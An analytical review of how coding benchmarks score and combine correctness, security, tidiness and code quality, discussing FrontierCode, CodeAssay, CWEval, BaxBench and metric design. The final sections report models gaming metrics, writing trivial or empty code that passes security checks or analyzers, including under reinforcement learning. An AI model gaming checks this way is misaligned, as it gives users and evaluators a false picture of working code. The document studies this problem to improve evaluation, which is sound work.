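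For each task, an agent that has seen the repository and the developers' final code writes criteria for three qualities. Clarity covers names and control flow, design covers how the code divides responsibilities, and repository fit covers consistency with neighboring files, tools and settings. In one task about automated checks, a patch fits the repository if it runs Python through the project's chosen tool, `uv`, and refers to outside components by exact version rather than by a label that may later point to different code. The agents that attempt the task never see these criteria.

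A model judge then grades each quality as 0 (a defect that should block merging), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (clearly good), and repeats this three times. A patch passes the quality gate if the median of the three totals is at least 3 and no quality gets a 0 more than once. Suppose a patch receives these grades:

| Vote | Clarity | Design | Repository fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
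| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The median total is 4, but two of the three votes were for a blocking defect in repository fit, so the patch fails even if its marks for clarity are high.

The gate rejected 50 of the 2,423 patches that passed the tests on the public repositories (2.1%), and 13 of the 103 that passed on the company's repository (12.6%). Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the company's stricter architecture and local conventions. That is plausible, but 10 of the 13 rejections were among the 36 passing patches from OpenCode, one of the three agent programs they tested. The other two programs had 3 rejections among 67 passing patches, or 4.5%.

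One rejected patch, written by GPT-5.5, redesigned a website's homepage and passed all the tests. The repository's settings for Prettier, a formatter, keep a closing bracket on the same line as the code before it, but the patch moved such brackets to a new line. It scored 0 for repository fit in all three votes. The judge was right that the patch broke a convention, but running Prettier would have fixed it, so it shouldn't get the same score as a serious design flaw. It would make more sense to run the project's formatter first and leave the judge to look for problems that tools can't detect.

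The 2.1% is far below the share of test-passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes patches rejected for not working correctly, and partly because it comes from older models and long-established projects. Many of the public repositories in the newer benchmark may also have looser conventions. In 90 of the 203 tasks with a recorded source, agents had written at least 99% of the original code. Lu and colleagues also discarded 34 of 309 tasks because the developers' own code failed the gate. This removed tasks where the rubric was too strict, but also some where the developers tolerated poor code.

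The judge may also be too lenient. Four of the company's engineers reviewed the rubrics for 28 tasks and endorsed 99.6% of the criteria for repository fit, which is good evidence that the criteria were sensible. But Lu and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's grades and maintainers' decisions on the same patches, so a 2.1% rejection rate could mean that agents now follow conventions well or that the judge misses most violations.

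## How should correctness and the other qualities be combined?

An evaluator who tests a program, times it and checks its style gets several scores. To choose between two programs or rank two models, the evaluator needs a rule for combining these scores, and different rules can produce different winners.

### Three candidates and four rules

Suppose three candidates attempt the same task, and an evaluator scores each from 0 to 1 on correctness (the share of tests passed), speed and tidiness. Candidate E is fast but fails a tenth of the tests. Candidate F passes every test but is untidy. Candidate G passes every test and is perfectly tidy but slow.

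| Candidate | Correctness | Speed | Tidiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| F | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| G | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A gate gives zero to any program that fails a test and grades the others on their remaining qualities. A joint pass requires a minimum score on every quality, and the joint pass rate is the share of programs that achieve this. A profile lists the scores side by side without a total.

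In the next table, the weighted sum gives correctness a weight of 0.5 and speed and tidiness 0.25 each. The gate averages speed and tidiness. The joint pass requires code to pass all tests and score at least 0.4 on both speed and tidiness.

| Rule | E | F | G | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 | E |
| Gate | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | G |
| Joint pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | F |
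| Profile | No total | No total | No total | None |

The weighted sum gives the broken program, E, the higher score. Giving correctness more weight helps only if the weight is very large. If speed and tidiness share the rest equally, correctness needs more than 75% of the weight for G to outscore E. If E failed only 1% of the tests, correctness would need about 97%. Scoring correctness as all or nothing works better, because any weight above 50% then guarantees that every program that passes outscores every program that fails. A model's average score could still mislead, because at a weight of 50%, a model whose programs were all fast and tidy but broken would score 0.5.

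The gate excludes E but still needs weights for the other qualities. Raising the weight of speed from 50% to 55% would put F ahead of G. The joint pass also depends on the chosen minimums. F and G both pass with a minimum of 0.2, but no candidate passes with 0.5. A profile avoids these choices, but it ranks one candidate above another only when the first is at least as good on every quality, which is not true of any pair here.

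A weighted sum is easiest to defend when people really do trade one quality for another at a known rate. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) has an example. Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, trained its model SWE-2 with the reward

$$R = S - \lambda C$$

where S is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is what the attempt costs, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Each of the model's effort levels has its own λ. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a successful attempt that cost $3 would earn 0.7, and ten percentage points of extra success would justify spending one more dollar. Customers face this trade-off whenever they choose a model. Nobody has established a similar rate between speed and tidiness. Even Zhong and colleagues' best weight for instruction following depended on which type of correlation they used.

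### Joint pass rates for security

A program that does nothing is safe from attack, so a security score means little unless the same program also works. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) asked a small DeepSeek model for a function that creates text files and writes a random digit in each. The first version passed the tests but did not check the directory name, which an attacker could use to reach a forbidden folder. They then added CodeGuard+, a technique that steers a model towards secure code. The new version no longer created or wrote any files, so it would pass every security check.

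Most studies of such techniques would miss this failure because they measure security on one set of tasks and correctness on another. Even on a single set, separate rates don't show how many programs are both correct and secure. If 60% of a model's programs are correct and 70% are secure, anywhere from 30% to 60% could be both.

Dai and colleagues therefore checked both qualities on the same code. They tested four techniques from 2023 and 2024 on two collections of more than 1,000 tasks each. Many of the techniques lowered the original model's combined performance by more than half, often because they deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. The models were old, so the loss may differ in size for current ones.

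CWEval and BaxBench, two security benchmarks, use joint pass rates. As Kadam describes them, CWEval's func-sec@k uses the pass@k formula but counts a program as a success only if it is both functional and secure. Suppose six of ten programs work, seven are secure and three are both. Func-sec@1 is then 0.3, while the functional pass rate is 0.6. Func-sec@5 is about 0.92, but that helps users only if they can identify a working, secure program among the five. BaxBench's sec_pass@k similarly counts programs that pass all the tests and resist all the benchmark's exploits, which are attacks it runs against the finished program.

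On BaxBench, exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs, so a model that solved 60% of the tasks would have a sec_pass@1 of about 30%. Results on real projects are lower. Kadam cites an agent whose solutions to SusVibes tasks worked 57% of the time but were secure only 11.8% of the time. On a newer benchmark built from 150 real vulnerabilities, the best of six frontier agents wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of 450 tasks.

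These rates also depend on how the evaluator detects vulnerabilities. Static analyzers disagree widely. In one comparison that Kadam cites, Bandit flagged 28–46% of the programs, while CodeQL flagged 9.1–17% of the same programs. In another, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed in Java code. A successful exploit is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than an analyzer's warning. But a failed exploit rules out only that attack, so joint rates based on exploits can still overstate security.

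A joint pass rate also gives a secure program that fails one test the same score as an empty function. Dai and colleagues consider this too strict, since a developer could often fix such a program quickly. Their measure, SAFE, gives partial credit for the share of tests passed, with an exponential adjustment that keeps the credit very small for programs that pass only a few. Partial credit, which Dibia and colleagues' hybrid score also gives, makes more sense for code that a programmer will finish by hand than for code that goes straight into use.

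### CodeAssay reports no total

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports a profile of separate measures. Its benchmark has 185 Python tasks in ten categories, from text processing to databases. A program counts as correct if it passes all of a task's hidden tests. For correct programs, CodeAssay also reports style violations per 100 lines, cyclomatic complexity and warnings from two security analyzers, each in its own unit, with program length as context. The researchers did not combine these measures because "any weighting would encode a preference we cannot justify from the data".

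The study tested seven commercial models, each with an ordinary prompt and one that emphasized security. With the ordinary prompt, correctness ranged from 77.3% to 98.9%. To compare the other properties fairly, the study used only the 120 tasks that every model solved with both prompts. No model was best on every property. Combining the properties into a single score would have put one model first, but which one would have depended on the weight given to each property.

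Restricting the comparison to shared tasks avoids the problem seen in EffiBench, where a weak model looked efficient because it had solved only a few easy problems. But the weakest model largely determines which tasks remain, so the comparison leaves out many hard ones, where differences in quality might be larger.

The profile also shows a side effect that a combined score could hide. The security prompt made every model's programs longer and more complex, without consistently reducing the analyzers' warnings or significantly changing correctness. If a combined score had given enough weight to security warnings, a model whose warnings fell slightly could have appeared to improve.

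A profile leaves the decision to the reader, which is reasonable when readers have different needs. A team that maintains a payment system, for example, may care much more about complexity than a team that writes short scripts. But a company that must choose one model still has to weigh the scores, and an unstated weighting is harder to criticize than a published one.

### FrontierCode grades only what a maintainer could merge

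FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, puts a gate in front of a weighted score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, presented it in June as a measure of whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's patch. Tests alone are a poor guide to that decision, as METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had found. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. The grading covers six qualities:

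| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Behavioral correctness | It adds its own tests to the project and runs them |
| Regression safety | It runs commands that fail if the patch broke existing code |
| Mechanical cleanliness | It runs the project's build, linter and style checks |
| Test correctness | It runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | It limits which files and how many lines the patch may change |
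| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with written criteria |

For each task, the maintainer marks every criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are criteria a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it, such as passing the tests and leaving unrelated files unchanged. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Cognition also publishes the pass rate, which is the share of patches that meet every blocker. A model's average score cannot exceed its pass rate, because failing patches score zero and passing patches score at most 100%.

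Running the agent's tests on the old code catches tests that check nothing. If a test for a bug fix passes before the fix, it can't be detecting the bug. But this check is easy to satisfy when a task adds a new function, because any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, even if the test never checks the result.

Some limits on scope count files and lines, while others need a language model, for instance to check that a change stays within one function. These limits penalize an agent that rewrites half a module to fix one line. They could also reject a sound fix made in an unexpected place, a fault that Raghavendra and colleagues found in their rubrics.

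For complex tasks, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the tests, or sometimes the application code, to the names and wording the agent chose. This should prevent many of the false failures in SWE-bench Verified, where a test could reject a patch for lacking a function called `get_annotation`. But a model that edits tests may also weaken them, a risk that Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests shared.

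The task that Cognition uses as its public example shows what the quality criteria add. A C++ project prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to route them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds a prefix and always prints to the standard error stream. Some warnings have several lines. A shortened version of the two solutions looks like this:

```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
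              << "Use it with care.\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same place. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, which sends only the first line through the new function and writes the rest directly to standard error (`std::cerr`). If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the warning would be split between the file and the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

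The objection is sound, since the task was to put all warnings under one function's control. It is more debatable whether the fault deserves the same score as code that doesn't compile, and a gate allows no intermediate score. An ordinary test of the output can't detect the fault, but a test could do so by redirecting `LOG_WARNING()` to a file and checking whether the whole warning ends up there. That would be firmer evidence than a model's opinion of the style.

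### Scores on FrontierCode

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 3.8%. Each figure is the average of five runs at the effort level where the model did best.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) introduced a harder version. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines. The new version also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

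| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 11 points to 28. Adding blockers can widen a gap even if the models' skill at each one stays the same. Suppose a task has seven independent blockers, and a strong model has a 95% chance of clearing each one while a weaker model has a 90% chance. The models pass 70% and 48% of the time. With ten blockers, they pass 60% and 35% of the time. Both pass rates fall a lot, and the weaker model's falls more, so scores from two versions of a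 gated benchmark are not comparable. Larger and more varied tasks probably also account for much of the growth in the gap.

Cognition has an interest in these results because it sells a coding agent and trains its own models. When it released SWE-2 in September, it advertised the model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. On the new version, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models in the table, but it kept its lead of about six points over Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained it. SWE-2 lost 26.1 points and Kimi K3 lost 26.5, so SWE-2's fall is not strong evidence that Cognition tuned it to the old benchmark.

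Outsiders can't easily check the grading. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which stops models from learning the answers in training but also stops other researchers from examining the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Lu and colleagues describe the benchmark's accuracy inconsistently. They report an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro in one place, and 81% fewer false passes and false failures than other leading benchmarks in another. Because a language model grades code quality, that part of the score may reflect the biases of model judges, such as leniency towards code with flattering comments.

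### When a score becomes a target

All these designs become less reliable once people optimize for the scores they produce. A developer can train a model on a score, have an agent revise its code until the score rises, or generate many programs and keep the highest-scoring one. Any of these methods can produce programs that score well without being good.

Selecting programs by a quality score can make that score a much worse guide, even if the model has not changed. Suppose one in 20 generated programs does almost nothing and so gets no warnings from a static analyzer, while every real program gets at least one. With a single sample, the user gets a near-empty program 5% of the time. If the user instead gets the program with the fewest warnings out of 16 samples, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Running good tests first and discarding the programs that fail would remove the near-empty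 ones.

Kadam found signs of such gaming in a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code. Some techniques produced fixes that satisfied an analyzer but not human reviewers, and some models trained by reinforcement learning learned to write trivial code. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality besides the one targeted for improvement, so most would not have detected gaming. Of the techniques that improved their target, about a quarter had no effect, mixed effects or a negative effect on correctness, and for nearly three in ten, correctness was not reported.

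Kadam then ran ten techniques on four models and compared them with best-of-n sampling, which generates n programs and keeps the one that ranks highest. Kadam's ranking relied heavily on a static analyzer. Every method had the same limit on model calls, because a technique that makes eight calls should beat a single attempt just by having more tries. On measures that the ranking did not use, best-of-n matched or beat most of the techniques, including planning, self-review and a separate reviewing agent, in at least 13 of 16 comparisons.

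Repeatedly revising code to satisfy an analyzer beat best-of-n only on the analyzer's own issue counts. It also lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+ by up to 9.94 points, even though every revision had to pass the public tests. That loss may be specific to HumanEval+, which the models have probably seen in training. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique clearly changed correctness. For two of the four models, the programs chosen by best-of-n passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew.

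In a larger comparison on one model, Gemma 4 31B, Kadam tested 66 techniques from the literature. By simple averages, 51 improved their target over a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n, only one was better and 22 were worse by a margin beyond the 95% interval. If all 66 were exactly as good as best-of-n, one or two would be expected to look better by chance. The other 43 could still have small real advantages within the margin of error. Techniques for secure code reduced analyzer warnings far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure.

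The review has a single author, and Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted most of the data. A second person, who rechecked a sample without seeing the model's decisions, agreed with 91% of its screening decisions based on titles and abstracts, 80% of those based on full texts, and 79% of its readings of whether a technique had helped or harmed. The counts from the literature are therefore approximate. The new experiments don't depend on those readings, but the choice of the 66 techniques depends on which studies the review included.

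### Checks for a new metric

These failures suggest that a new metric should be tested on whether it scores a working program above a near-copy with a small bug, as in LoCaL's look-alike pairs. The test set also needs harmless near-copies, such as a program with one variable renamed, which LoCaL lacks.

The metric should also give full marks for correctness to working programs that look nothing like the reference, such as the one-line palindrome checker. Its developers should report both false passes and false failures on the same tasks, because a metric could avoid false passes by rejecting every program, or false failures by accepting every program.

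FrontierCode similarly tests the grader for every task, first by trying to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution past it, then by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference and checking that it passes. In CodeAssay's audit, the reviewer found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 59 of the 138 tasks reviewed in detail, and 28 tasks had tests that required something the description didn't mention. After the repairs, Siddeeq and colleagues regraded 1,890 stored programs. The overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, because 83 programs that had passed now failed and 87 that had failed now passed. But the gap between the best and worst models nearly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

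For qualities such as readability, the metric should agree with human ratings. Each program needs several raters, since programmers often disagree, and the programs should solve the same tasks so that the metric can't succeed just by detecting harder tasks. The metric should also beat a simple baseline such as the number of lines, which predicted analyzer warnings better than the maintainability index did. FrontierCode calibrates each rubric with four solutions written to score at different points between 0 and 100%. This confirms that the rubric can separate them, but the same person writes the rubric and the solutions, so ratings by other maintainers would be stronger evidence.

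Anyone who then optimizes the metric should keep a separate measure out of the optimization. CodeAssay does this by splitting its tests. The model sees one half and may use the results to repair its program once, while the other half determines the grade. However, the same people wrote both halves, so both may miss the same bugs. An independent kind of measurement is safer. For example, researchers can check a technique that reduces analyzer warnings by running exploits against the resulting code, and they can check a model trained on rubric grades by looking at maintainers' decisions on its code. If the optimized score keeps rising while the independent one stays flat or falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the metric instead of writing better code.
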